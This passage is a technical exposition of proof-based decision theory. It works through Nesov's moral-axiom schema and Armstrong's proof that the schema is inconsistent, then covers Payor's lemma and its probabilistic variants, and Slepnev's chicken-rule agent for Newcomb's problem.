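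In Nesov's example, an agent can take action 1, which is worth 10, or action 2, which is worth 5. The programmer picks a new, undefined symbol B and writes the agent so that it takes action 1 if it finds a proof of B and action 2 if it finds a proof of ¬B. M then proves B as follows.

1. □B → A=1, by the agent's program.
2. A=1 → U=10, by the world's program.
3. □B → U=10, from lines 1 and 2.
4. U≤10, by the world's program.
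5. B, from lines 3 and 4 and the moral axiom for B.

The agent finds this proof, takes action 1 and gets 10. A proof of ¬B would lead the agent to take action 2 and get only 5, so there is no matching argument for ¬B. If the programmer had swapped the two payoffs, the same reasoning would have proved ¬B.

One reader expected this to fail because of Löb's theorem. If the agent does whatever it proves it will do, then M proves □(A=1) → A=1, and so M proves A=1 no matter what action 1 is worth. Nesov answered that the agent looks for a proof of B, not for a proof about its action. Line 1 leads from □B to A=1, and getting back to B requires the moral axiom, which is supposed to apply only when action 1 brings the best possible utility.

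People usually add an axiom to a theory because they think it is true, but a moral axiom makes S a theorem because a proof of S would be useful. This does no harm for a symbol like B, which has no meaning, because there is no fact about B to get wrong. But the schema covers every S. Suppose an agent produces the maximum utility when it sees a proof that 2+2=5. Then there is a valid moral argument in M for 2+2=5. Most of the schema's problems come from cases like this.

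### Decision theory without an agent

Nesov described the result as a different, less agent-centred way of looking at updateless decision theory. In the 2010 design, a particular program called agent() searches for proofs. M isn't a program, and no agent has a privileged place in it. Its theorems depend on how any agents in the world would respond to them, and there could be one such agent, several or none. These agents may use their own proof searches or other inference systems. Nesov thought of M as serving as their preference, an abstract computation that determines what each should do in its situation.

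If several agents have to coordinate, M needs a theorem that fixes all their strategies together. One commenter didn't see how undefined symbols could bring this about, and asked whether two similar players in a prisoner's dilemma would work out that their actions depend on the same symbol. The players don't have to work this out, because M contains the definitions of both. Suppose the first cooperates if M proves B1, the second cooperates if M proves B2, and U is the sum of their payoffs, which is highest when both cooperate. A proof of "B1 and B2" would then secure the highest utility, so the schema makes that statement a theorem, and each player only has to check whether M proves its own symbol.

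This depends on all players sharing the same U. If each player cares only about its own payoff, Nesov's proposal doesn't specify whose utility belongs in the axioms.

### From "A=a" to "□(A=a)"

Near the end of the post, Nesov suggested ignoring the "philosophical bells and whistles" and looking at one technical change. The older agents rely on consequence statements of the form A=a → U=u. The new approach instead uses statements of the form □(A=a) → U=u, which describe what would follow if the theory proved that the agent takes action a.

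The older form causes problems if an agent knows what it is going to do. As Nesov noted in the discussion of *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, an agent that has proved A=2 can also prove that action 1 leads to any utility at all. The 2010 agent avoids this problem only by acting before it could find such a proof.

With the newer form, a proof of A=2 doesn't refute the premise □(A=1). To refute it, M would have to prove that it has no proof of A=1, which would imply that M is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, M can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This blocks the usual way spurious arguments arise. Nesov hoped that a theory of this kind could eventually prove what its agents will do without harming their decisions.

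However, a conditional is also true whenever its conclusion is true. If M proves A=2 and U=5, then it also proves □(A=1) → U=5, even if action 1 would have brought 10. Unlike in the earlier failure, 5 is the utility the agent really gets, but the conditional still gives no information about action 1. Several of the problems below come from conditionals that hold only because M has already proved their conclusions.

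### Armstrong's collapse

Stuart Armstrong showed in the comments that the schema is inconsistent, and Nesov edited the post to acknowledge this. Armstrong's argument begins by putting ⊥ in place of S and letting v be an upper bound on U that M can easily prove.

1. [(□⊥ → U=v) and U≤v] → ⊥. This is the moral axiom for ⊥.
2. U≤v, by the choice of v.
3. ¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → U=v), because a false premise implies anything.
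4. ¬□⊥ → ⊥, from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. □⊥, from line 4.

So M proves that it is inconsistent. That alone doesn't make it inconsistent, as the earlier example of PA with the extra axiom □⊥ showed, but it is a bad sign. If M is consistent, then it proves for each particular number that the number doesn't code a proof of ⊥, while also proving that some number does. Logicians call such a theory omega-inconsistent, and Armstrong remarked that anyone who requires omega-consistency can stop here.

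He then derived a contradiction. A proof of ⊥ extends to a proof of any statement, so M can use □⊥ to prove □S for every S. Given □S, the premise □S → U=u in the moral axiom is equivalent to U=u, so the axiom reduces to U=u → S. Suppose M can show that U has one of finitely many values, say 5 or 10. Then M proves U=5 → S and U=10 → S, and therefore S. Since S was arbitrary, M proves every statement.

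The second half of this argument works without the first. If U=u, then □S → U=u is true because its conclusion is true, and U≤u is true as well. The moral axiom therefore gives U=u → S, whether or not S has a proof. The clause U≤u was meant to express that u is the best possible utility, but it only requires the actual utility not to exceed u. The utility the agent actually gets always meets this requirement, even if the agent has done badly.

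Fixing u at the known upper bound v, which is closer to Nesov's description in words, doesn't rescue the schema, because the first half of Armstrong's argument still applies. Nesov noted that the moral axiom for ⊥ is equivalent to "□⊥ and not U=v", and that neither part should hold. In his example v is 10, so M would prove that the agent doesn't get 10. But M also proves □⊥, hence □B, hence A=1 and U=10, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises whenever M can show that a proof of some statement would lead to U=v, because □⊥ implies that M proves that statement too. The theory is therefore inconsistent in every case where the moral axioms would have been useful.

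Nesov's first reaction was that one shouldn't add moral axioms for statements that are easy to refute, and he wanted to see whether this could contain the damage. It can't. Suppose F is any statement that is hard to settle either way, and M has the moral axiom for "B and F". A proof of "B and F" contains a proof of B, so it would lead the agent to take action 1 and get 10. M therefore proves "B and F". By the same reasoning it proves "B and not F", so it proves both F and not F, even though neither of the combined statements was easy to refute.

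### After one success, everything follows

Nesov had listed several problems before Armstrong's comment, one of which was that the schema can handle only what he called knowably perfect decisions. Utility must have an upper bound that the agent can reach, and M must prove both that nothing exceeds the bound and that a certain theorem would reach it. Suppose the best available action yields a utility of 9 and M can prove only that U is at most 10. With u=9, M can't prove the clause U≤9, and with u=10, no available action reaches the bound. In the intended use of the schema, no moral axiom then applies, so the agent gets no advice on choosing between two imperfect options.

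Another problem arises when the schema works as Nesov wanted. In the example, M proves B, so it also proves □B, and from that A=1 and U=10. Since U=10 is a theorem, □S → U=10 is a theorem for any other statement S, and the moral axiom for S then makes S a theorem. This includes ¬B and ⊥, so M is inconsistent.

Nesov thought this might not be so bad, because once utility is optimal it no longer matters what the theory proves. He told a commenter that the theory didn't seem to explode before that point, and hoped for "a less perfectionist variant" that would improve matters gradually without exploding at any stage. (Armstrong's argument shows that this was too optimistic about the schema as written.)

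"Before" and "after" are also a problem because a theory has all its theorems at once, even though an agent finds proofs in some order and may well find the short proof of B first. M can prove that a proof of B leads to action 1 only if it can also prove that the agent won't find a proof of ¬B earlier, and after an explosion both proofs exist. Nesov saw that explosions make it harder for a moral axiom to apply, since this requires proving in M what the agents will do with M's theorems.

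### Wei Dai's coordination game

Nesov illustrated this with a game that Wei Dai had devised to expose a fault in the first version of updateless decision theory. Two copies of one program run in separate rooms. One receives the input 1 and the other the input 2, and each has to choose Left or Right. Each gets 10 dollars if their choices differ, and nothing otherwise. The program's goal is to maximize the total the two copies receive.

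In the first version of the theory, each copy asks what follows if every copy with its input chooses Left. Nothing definite follows, because the payoff also depends on the copy with the other input. Dai's remedy was to have each copy choose a whole policy, which assigns an action to each input. Two of the four policies earn $20 in total. If both copies break the tie in the same way, for example by alphabetical order, they choose the same policy, and each takes the action it assigns to its own input.

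Nesov's version has two undefined symbols, one for each copy. Copy 1 goes Left if M proves B1 and Right if M proves ¬B1, and copy 2 does the same with B2. A proof of "B1 and not B2" would earn the full 20 dollars, so its moral axiom ought to apply, but the same is true of "B2 and not B1". If both become theorems, M is inconsistent, and it is hard to say which proofs the copies will find first or what they will earn. If M can't predict the earnings, neither moral axiom applies after all. Nesov left open what would happen, adding that "some different clever statement" might lead the copies to the right actions.

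He also suspected that the schema should cover only some special kind of theorem, and that it should compare a theorem's consequences with those of particular rival theorems rather than with an unconditional upper bound. Here the rivals are equally good, so comparing them wouldn't be enough to choose one.

### A rule of inference instead of an axiom

A commenter suggested replacing the axiom with a rule of inference that lets M infer S once it has proved (□S → U=u) and U≤u. Armstrong's argument starts from the falsity of ⊥ and works backwards to □⊥, which isn't possible with a rule because a rule has no contrapositive. The commenter wasn't confident in the suggestion, but thought a contradiction would now probably require an argument in the style of Löb's theorem. Nesov agreed that he had intended one-way inference, but still preferred to keep the standard rules of logic if he could.

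Deriving a contradiction requires much less than Löb's theorem. Suppose the agent takes action 1 if M proves B and action 2 otherwise, with the same payoffs as before.

1. □⊥ → □B, because a proof of ⊥ extends to a proof of B.
2. □B → A=1, by the agent's program.
3. A=1 → U=10, by the world's program.
4. □⊥ → U=10, from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. U≤10, by the world's program.
6. ⊥, from lines 4 and 5 by the new rule.

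Every line before the last is true. If M were inconsistent, it would prove B, and the agent would take the best action. Nesov's rule is meant to pick out theorems with good effects, and a proof of ⊥ would have one in this world, so a contradiction is as good a theorem as B by its standard. The "B and F" trick also works against the rule, for any F.

### Relevance logic

Another commenter pointed to relevance logic, since "pulling on one side but not the other" seemed to be just what relevance logics were for. These are systems in which an implication requires some connection between its premise and its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* explains that logicians developed them to avoid the so-called paradoxes of implication. Three of the paradoxes on its list matter here:

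- ¬p → (p → q), where anything follows from a false premise. Armstrong's third line has this form.
- p → (q → p), where a truth follows from anything. This is how every moral axiom fires after one success.
- (p and ¬p) → q, where a contradiction implies everything. The step from □⊥ to □B relies on it.

So relevance logic would block the derivations above, though not quite for the reason the commenter gave. The best-known relevance logics keep contraposition, so one can still infer the negation of an implication's antecedent from the negation of its consequent. The moral axiom for ⊥ therefore still yields the negation of "□⊥ implies U=v". In classical logic, it follows from that negation that □⊥ holds and U=v does not. This inference fails in relevance logic, because an implication there requires more than the right truth values for its two parts.

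Turning the remark into a proposal would take a lot of work. The theory still has to reason about how programs run and about its own proofs, and everything said so far about □, including the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem, assumes classical logic. Someone would have to rebuild that part and then prove the result consistent, because blocking the known derivations of ⊥ doesn't rule out new ones.

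A more sceptical reader doubted that the "if" of ordinary logic could express what depends on a decision, and recommended building Judea Pearl's causal calculus into the logic. In Pearl's calculus, a model specifies which variables depend on which, and one evaluates an action by setting its variable and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. That would avoid vacuous conditionals. But someone has to supply the model, and when a predictor runs its own version of the agent, the dependence that the model must specify is what the proof search was supposed to discover.

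### Only symbols without content

Someone also asked whether it would help to restrict the schema to symbols without content, like B. This removes the moral axioms for ⊥, for 2+2=5 and for "B and F". It also makes the theory consistent, because every remaining moral axiom has the form "if such-and-such, then B", and these are all true if one reads B as a trivially true statement. But the restriction must exclude ¬B, because in the original example, once M has proved B, ¬B follows from U=10 and the moral axiom for ¬B.

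Consistency isn't enough if the axioms still allow every u. Suppose the agent again takes action 1 if M proves B and action 2 otherwise, but the payoffs are swapped, so that action 1 brings 5 and action 2 brings 10. M proves that U is 5 or 10. As shown above, the moral axioms give U=5 → B and U=10 → B, so M proves B. The agent takes action 1 and gets 5. M is still consistent, but the agent would have taken action 1 whatever its payoff.

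Fixing u at the upper bound of 10 repairs this. With the original payoffs, M still proves B by the five lines of Nesov's example. With the payoffs swapped, a proof of B would bring 5, and the moral axiom becomes ¬□B → B. If M could prove B from this axiom, one could read B as false throughout the proof and obtain a proof in PA that M doesn't prove B. PA would then prove that M is consistent and, since M contains PA, that PA itself is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So M doesn't prove B, and the agent takes action 2 by default and gets 10.

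With these two restrictions, Nesov's idea works for a choice between two actions, but it can fail with three. Suppose the agent takes action 1 if M proves B1, otherwise action 2 if M proves B2, and otherwise action 3, and suppose that only action 2 brings the best utility. To apply the moral axiom for B2, M has to show that a proof of B2 would lead to action 2. That is true as long as M doesn't also prove B1, but M can't show that it doesn't prove B1, because that would establish its own consistency. M proves neither symbol, and the agent takes action 3.

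The coordination game fails in the same way if each copy goes Left when M proves its symbol and Right otherwise. A proof of B1 would bring 20 dollars only if M didn't prove B2, and M can't rule out that it proves B2. It proves neither, so both copies go Right and earn nothing. A programmer could instead use a single symbol C, and tell copy 1 to go Left if M proves C and copy 2 to always go Right. M then proves C, and the copies earn the 20 dollars. But the programmer has broken the symmetry for them, which was the hard part of the game.

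### Two decision rules in one theory

Nesov's original example has another flaw, unrelated to the moral axioms. A commenter first read □B → A=1 and □¬B → A=2 as additional axioms, then concluded that they must be instructions in the agent's program. Nesov replied that they were both axioms and instructions. M has to contain them, since without □B → A=1 the moral axiom for B would never apply. But if M contains both statements, it proves its own consistency.

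1. □⊥ → □B and □⊥ → □¬B, because a proof of ⊥ extends to a proof of anything.
2. □⊥ → (A=1 and A=2), from line 1 and the two decision rules.
3. ¬□⊥, from line 2, because A has only one value.

By the second incompleteness theorem, M is inconsistent.

An actual program doesn't satisfy both rules without qualification, because it searches through proofs in some order and acts on the first proof of B or ¬B that it finds. Its code implies only that A=1 if a proof of B comes first, and A=2 if a proof of ¬B comes first. To derive □B → A=1, M would also have to prove that no proof of ¬B comes earlier. Critics found the same gap in careless versions of the five-and-ten argument. An agent that takes action 1 if M proves B, and action 2 otherwise, avoids this difficulty because its second rule begins with ¬□B instead of □¬B.

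The same argument also limits the change that Nesov thought most important. Suppose M proves both □(A=1) → U=10 and □(A=2) → U=5. If M were inconsistent, it would prove both A=1 and A=2, so U would be both 10 and 5. M therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that M is inconsistent. In a consistent theory, all provable statements of the form □(A=a) → U=u must therefore give the same utility. An agent can't use them as the 2010 agent used its list, which gave a utility for each action so that the agent could choose the action with the largest. Nesov also wanted to compare the consequences of one theorem with those of its rivals, and the same problem arises if the statements being compared are about proofs in M and M itself has to prove them.

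## A consistent version: acting on what being provable would bring about

Instead of adding an axiom to PA, one can look for a sentence of arithmetic that is already tied to the consequences of its own provability. This keeps Nesov's main idea without the moral axioms that caused the contradictions.

### Defining B instead of adding an axiom

Take the agent that chooses action 1 if PA proves B and action 2 otherwise, and let W be the statement that the best possible outcome occurs. Instead of leaving B undefined, as Nesov did, let B be a sentence for which PA proves

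B ↔ □(□B → W)

So B holds exactly when PA proves that a proof of B would bring about the best outcome. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists, even though W depends on an agent that consults B. B is just a name for a sentence already in PA's language, so defining it adds no axiom and doesn't affect PA's consistency. The equation adapts a condition that James Payor proposed for cooperating agents. Using it in place of moral axioms is new, as are the calculations for the two cases below.

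Suppose first that only action 1 brings the best outcome. The agent takes action 1 exactly when □B holds, so PA proves W ↔ □B, and the equation becomes B ↔ □(□B → □B). The formula inside the outer box is a tautology, so B is true at every world on the chain. PA therefore proves B, and the agent takes action 1.

Now suppose that only action 2 brings the best outcome. Then PA proves W ↔ ¬□B. Since □B → ¬□B is equivalent to ¬□B, the equation becomes B ↔ □¬□B.

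| World | B | □B | W, which is ¬□B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 and above | false | false | true |

At world 0, B is true because it is equivalent to a boxed sentence. But ¬□B is false at world 0, so B is false at every later world. This is the column of □⊥, so B is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA. PA doesn't prove B, and the agent rightly takes action 2. But PA can't prove that the agent does so, because W is false at worlds 0 and 1.

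PA could prove □B → W for a bad reason, by refuting □B, but only if it also proved its own consistency. A reader raised a similar worry under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a February 2023 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and got this familiar answer. The protection depends on □ covering proofs of any length, since PA can often prove that a sentence has no proof shorter than some fixed limit.

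### Two sentences with one goal

In Wei Dai's coordination game, where the two copies earn their 20 dollars only if they choose differently, give each copy its own sentence:

- B1 ↔ □(□B1 → W)
- B2 ↔ □(□B2 → W)

Each copy goes Left if PA proves its sentence and Right otherwise, so W is the statement that PA proves exactly one of the two sentences. Exchanging B1 and B2 leaves the pair of equations unchanged, so the exchanged pair is also a solution. Since solutions are unique even for several equations at once, as *A primer on provability logic* notes, PA proves B1 ↔ B2 and therefore that W is false. Both sentences are equivalent to □⊥, as in the table, so both copies go Right and earn nothing. Nesov's version risked making M inconsistent here, whereas in this version the copies only lose the game.

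The symmetry of the definitions isn't essential to the failure. A derivation in the discussion of Critch's post, originally about a pair of agents, carries over to any B defined in this way:

1. B → □B. B is equivalent to a boxed sentence, and every boxed sentence implies its own provability by the third derivability condition.
2. B → □□B, from line 1 by the third condition again.
3. B → □(□B → W), by definition.
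4. B → □W, from lines 2 and 3 by the second condition.
5. □W → □(□B → W), because W implies any conditional that ends in W.
6. □W → B, from line 5 and the definition.

So B is equivalent to □W. Any two sentences defined from the same W are therefore equivalent, even if agents use them differently. The definition also doesn't help the three-action agent on which Nesov's restricted axioms failed. That agent checks B1 before B2, and PA proves both or neither, so the agent never takes action 2, even when only action 2 is best.

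To break the tie in the coordination game, the copies have to respond differently to their sentences. Suppose copy 1 still goes Left if PA proves B1, but copy 2 goes Right if PA proves B2 and Left otherwise. One program can contain both rules, because the copies receive different inputs. Now the copies always choose differently, so PA proves W, B1 and B2, and they earn the 20 dollars. But they would have earned it even if PA had proved neither sentence, so their success is due to the programmer's choice of rules. A less contrived remedy is to list the four policies in an order that both copies share and have them adopt the first one that PA proves to be good enough. The statements PA has to prove must then mention the policy itself, as they do in modal UDT (a later version of proof-based UDT written in provability logic).

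### Payor's lemma

When action 1 was best, the box contained a tautology, so B was easy to prove. The case where W is B itself, so that B ↔ □(□B → B), is less obvious because PA doesn't prove every sentence of the form □B → B. **Payor's lemma** settles this case using only one direction of the equivalence. It states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, gives a proof in six lines.

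1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first and second derivability conditions.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by the first condition.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. On this reading, if a group provably cooperates whenever it has verified its own trustworthiness, then it does cooperate.

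Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so for PA one could stop there and apply the theorem. Payor's lemma is useful because it assumes less about □. Its proof doesn't need the third derivability condition or the specially constructed self-referential sentence used in the usual proof of Löb's theorem. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every modal logic in which □ obeys the first two conditions. Critch counts about six lines of logic for Payor's proof, compared with 18 for Löb's.

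The trivial reading of □x as x shows the difference between Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma. All three derivability conditions still hold, but □x → x is now true of every x, so Löb's theorem would prove everything. The theorem fails on this reading because the kind of self-referential sentence its proof requires no longer exists. The assumption of Payor's lemma becomes (x → x) → x, which is equivalent to x, so the lemma only derives x from x.

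In return, Payor's lemma assumes more about x. By line 2, □(□x → x) follows from □x, so an agent that satisfies Payor's assumption must act on evidence that looks weaker than □x. In PA, Löb's theorem makes the two statements equivalent, so the evidence is just as strong. *Is there only one FairBot?* uses this kind of equivalence to show that Payor's condition for cooperating agents describes an agent that decision theorists had already defined another way.

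*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) posed a related open problem, conjecturing that one can prove Löb's theorem without the auxiliary sentence by constructing an entire proof that refers to itself. Payor's lemma doesn't settle the conjecture, because it starts from a different assumption. It also doesn't remove self-reference from the applications, where x usually describes agents that reason about x.

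A reader commenting on Critch's first post gave an even shorter proof, using the worlds from the Background section. Suppose the assumption of the lemma holds at every world but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so below u there is a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a world below v where x is false, which contradicts □x at v. This proof works even if the worlds descend forever, unlike the corresponding argument for Löb's theorem, which needs a lowest world of a certain kind.

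*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, measures simplicity by the depth of such arguments (a Kripke frame is a set of worlds and a relation specifying which worlds are visible from which). Its proof that two agents cooperate goes two worlds deep with Payor's condition and four with the older one. The post treats two as the right depth, since a player imagines the other player imagining them and goes no further. A follow-up from July 2026, *How to read tableaux*, prints the longer argument as a diagram so that readers can at least see "how awful this is".

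### Versions with probabilities

If □x means "x has a probability above 0.85", the second derivability condition fails. Suppose x has probability 0.9, and there is a 0.1 probability that x is true and y is false. Then x → y also has probability 0.9, but y may have a probability of only 0.8. Payor's proof still works, because line 2 needs only the weaker rule that if the theory proves x → y, it also proves □x → □y.

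Abram Demski used a weakened condition of this kind in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, posted in March 2023. The difficulty is that the theory has to prove that its own probabilities follow the rules. Demski hadn't checked whether his two assumptions about this were consistent, but he conjectured that some translation of the lemma would hold in many approaches to self-referential probability. In November 2023, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* claimed a version for one existing probabilistic logic. Its author later called the framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of the core intuitions.

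In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), Demski argues that Löb's theorem can't carry over to probabilities, because one can be nearly certain that one's belief about x is accurate and still think x unlikely. Payor's lemma looks more promising to him, but the cooperation strategies built on it so far are fixed in advance for a known game. He tried to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure but didn't find one for the probabilistic case. In PA, his attempt comes close to the older proof-based procedure, but this is because of an equivalence that itself depends on Löb's theorem. LessWrong's reference page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalization only as a possibility.

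### What has consequences, an action or a proof

The definition of B treats a proof as the thing that has consequences. A contributor to the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* defends this view both for games between programs that prove things about each other and for one-player problems. In the games, the other player responds to what it can prove about an action. In a one-player problem, the action changes the world directly, but the contributor argues that provability still matters because the environment contains an implementation of the agent. That implementation acts when it finds a proof that an action is right, so whatever happens next traces back to the existence of the proof. The contributor admits that people mostly "just do stuff", but considers this a good model of someone thinking with a notebook open and plenty of time.

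For the agent in this section the argument is plainly correct, because its program takes action 1 exactly when PA proves B. The argument also applies to a predictor that runs a copy of the agent, since the copy's output depends on the same proof. It doesn't apply to a program that just returns a constant, because proofs about that program don't affect what it does. So the argument is better support for a way of building agents than for a general account of what "if I did this" means. Another participant in the discussion of Critch's first post was more modest, and called the ordinary conditional between two players' actions a "poor man's counterfactual". That conditional is true whenever the first player defects, and putting a box around its premise was meant to fix this.

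### Outcomes short of the best

B works only if W sets the right standard. Suppose the programmer thinks that utility could reach 10, but action 1 brings 9 and action 2 brings 0. If W means U=10, then W is false whatever the agent does. B is again equivalent to □⊥, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 0. A standard can also be too low. Let W mean U≥5, and suppose that action 1 brings 5 and action 2 brings 10. PA proves W, and therefore B, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. For the agent's choice to depend on the payoffs, the standard must be above the worse payoff and no higher than the better one, and the programmer may not know that range.

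It wouldn't solve the problem to try every standard in turn, from the highest down, with a separate sentence for each action. The sentences for one standard would all share the same W, so they would be equivalent and the agent couldn't use them to choose an action.

The Kripke-frame discussion contains a proposal for what the agent needs instead, which is a "complete report" that specifies the consequences of every available action. Boxed conditionals can't supply one directly. As the last section showed, a consistent theory can't prove both □(A=1) → U=10 and □(A=2) → U=5, because an inconsistent theory would prove both premises. The contributor who defended provability also suspected that □ should come with an assumption of consistency, since otherwise the agent's implementation might find a contradiction before it found the right proof. The two conditionals would then be:

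- (□(A=1) and ¬□⊥) → U=10
- (□(A=2) and ¬□⊥) → U=5

PA can prove both of these without contradiction. But if PA also proves A=2, then it proves □(A=2) and can show that a proof of A=1 would make PA inconsistent. That refutes the premise about action 1, so for every utility, PA proves that action 1 leads to it. Assuming consistency therefore brings back the spurious arguments that Nesov's boxes had blocked, unless the agent's design stops PA from proving in advance which action the agent will take.

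## Making one's own action unprovable: the chicken rule

An agent can keep PA from proving what it will do if its program includes an extra instruction to immediately take any action that PA proves it won't take. This is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The rule changes only the agent and adds no axiom to PA, so it can't make PA inconsistent. Nesov had stated the rule explicitly by April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." In December of that year, Slepnev published a design based on it, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself.

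### Three steps and two lemmas

As in the 2010 design, the agent has the source code of the world and of itself. It can also ask an oracle whether PA proves a given statement. (Slepnev allows other theories in place of PA.) It then does the following:

1. If PA proves A≠a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A=a → U=u. If there is none for some action, "break down and cry", which means stopping without a choice.
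3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev wanted to remove his earlier agent's limit on proof length, a number in the code that the world's program does not determine. But without a limit, an agent that accepts the first proof it finds about each action might prove a vacuous conditional before the genuine one.

Two lemmas show that this can't happen in Newcomb's problem. First, PA proves A=1 → U=1,000,000 and A=2 → U=1,000 from the code of world() alone. Second, PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved A=1 → U=42. Then A=1 would make U both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove A≠1. Step 1 would then return 1, or 2 if PA also proved A≠2 and the agent checked that first. Either way, PA would have proved that the agent doesn't take the action it does take, which is impossible if PA is sound. So step 2 finds exactly the two genuine utilities,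 whatever order the agent searches in, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 1,000,000.

The rule also blocks the derivation that leads the five-and-ten agent to take the five. In that derivation, A=10 → U=0 follows from A=5. But if PA proved A=5, it would also prove A≠10, and step 1 would make the agent take the ten (or the five, if PA also proved A≠5). We can therefore no longer argue from "PA proves A=5" to "A=5", so we can't use Löb's theorem to prove A=5.

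One reader objected that a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, without proving anything. Slepnev answered that his agent's code works for many different worlds.

### Why consistency is not enough

Slepnev's post originally said that a spurious proof would make the theory inconsistent. A reader pointed out that it would only make the theory unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. Whether the theory would be inconsistent or only unsound depends on the order in which step 1 checks the actions.

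Suppose the agent checks action a first and PA proves A≠a. Then PA proves □(A≠a). PA also proves, from the agent's code, that □(A≠a) implies A=a, so it proves A=a and is inconsistent. This argument is incomplete for the next action on the list, b. To derive A=b from □(A≠b), PA must also prove that step 1 didn't already stop at a, which requires proving that A≠a has no proof. PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable.

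The unsound but consistent theory from the Background section, T = PA + □⊥, shows that the gap is real. Suppose a Newcomb agent uses T and checks action 1 first. T proves that T is inconsistent, hence that T proves A≠1, hence that step 1 returns 1. So T proves A=1 and A≠2. But T is consistent, so it doesn't also prove A≠1. The agent therefore passes over action 1, finds the proof of A≠2, and takes both boxes, getting 1,000 dollars.

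If the theory is sound, step 1 never fires, however many actions the agent has. The discussion under the post showed that with only two actions, a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the theory is consistent and doesn't prove its own inconsistency. The commenter who completed the proof didn't know how to handle more than two actions.

### What counts as optimal

Slepnev claimed that the agent always returns the action that its theory proves optimal, if there is one. More exactly, suppose that PA is sound and proves a statement A=a → U=u for every available action a. Then it proves only one utility for each action, and the agent takes an action with the highest utility. "Optimal" is relative to the theory, because a stronger theory may prove consequences that PA can't.

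The claim doesn't cover worlds in which even one action has no provable utility. In those worlds the agent stops, however good its other options are. A reader proposed treating such an action as if it had utility 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but didn't want to call the result optimal. He said such worlds often arise from games in which the players aren't in identical positions, and he had no good solution for those. He thought the theory gave a satisfactory account of "fair" problems, where the consequence statements have easy proofs, but not of problems that are even slightly unfair.

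### What the oracle does

Slepnev's agent only asks its oracle whether a search through PA's proofs for a given sentence ever ends, and the program that carries out this search makes no oracle calls. A reader objected that no oracle could answer questions about programs that call the same oracle, but the agent doesn't need one that can. The sentence itself may be about a program that calls the oracle, so PA needs some assumptions about how the oracle behaves. For the Newcomb proof, it seems to be enough that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

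The oracle also makes the agent's action unprovable in PA. If an ordinary program returns 1, PA can prove that it does by tracing its steps. But a run of Slepnev's agent includes oracle answers such as "PA doesn't prove A≠1", which are true but unprovable in PA. So A=1 is true in a deterministic world, but PA can't prove it. PA can't prove the second lemma either, because proving that any sentence is unprovable would prove PA's own consistency, which PA can't do.

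A person can prove that the agent takes one box by working in a stronger theory than the one the agent consults, such as set theory when the agent consults PA. This confused one participant in the discussion, who argued that any theory able to prove A=1 must be unsound, because it would prove A≠2 and so cause the agent to take action 2. That argument applies only to the theory the agent consults.

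Since PA refutes none of the actions, adding A=a to PA gives a consistent theory for each action a. Nesov at first thought that this solved an old problem about counterfactuals, because each impossible choice now has a coherent theory of its consequences, though some of those consequences are very odd. He soon found the construction less interesting than he had hoped. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program whose behavior can't be worked out in PA would have much the same effect. But replacing it everywhere requires first finding all its copies in the world, which was the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

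### Without an oracle

A program that has to run on an ordinary computer can't make its action unprovable, because each step of its run can be proved in PA. It can only avoid finding the proof before it decides. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, described a way to do this based on the argument that no program can predict for every program whether it halts. If such a predictor existed, a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what was predicted. An agent can likewise search for proofs about its own action and do the opposite of what it finds.

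In Newcomb's problem, the two genuine consequence statements have short proofs that don't depend on the agent's code. Let L be the length of the longer proof, and let N be the number of steps the agent needs to find both when it searches proofs in order of length. If the agent also found a spurious statement within N steps, such as A=1 → U=0, that statement would conflict with the genuine one about A=1, and combining their proofs would give a proof of A≠1 only a little longer than 2L. The programmer therefore picks a larger number M, enough steps to cover all proofs of that length. The agent first searches for M steps and acts against any prediction of its own action that it finds. If PA is sound, it finds none, so it also finds no spurious statement within N steps and behaves as intended.

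The drawback is that the programmer must know L. A commenter pointed out that raising the threshold may raise L too, because the threshold is part of the agent's code and changing the code can change the length of proofs about the agent. Nesov conceded that this was possible, though not in his example, and that one needs a bound on L that still holds after the threshold goes up.

In February 2023 another LessWrong contributor independently arrived at a form of the rule that doesn't need L. The agent considers each action in turn, searching proofs in order of length until it finds one that gives the action's utility. If it first finds a refutation of the action, it takes that action. So if the shortest proof of a consequence statement for the action has length n, PA has no refutation of that action with length n or less. Nesov told the contributor that the idea already existed as the chicken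 rule, and the contributor added a note saying so.

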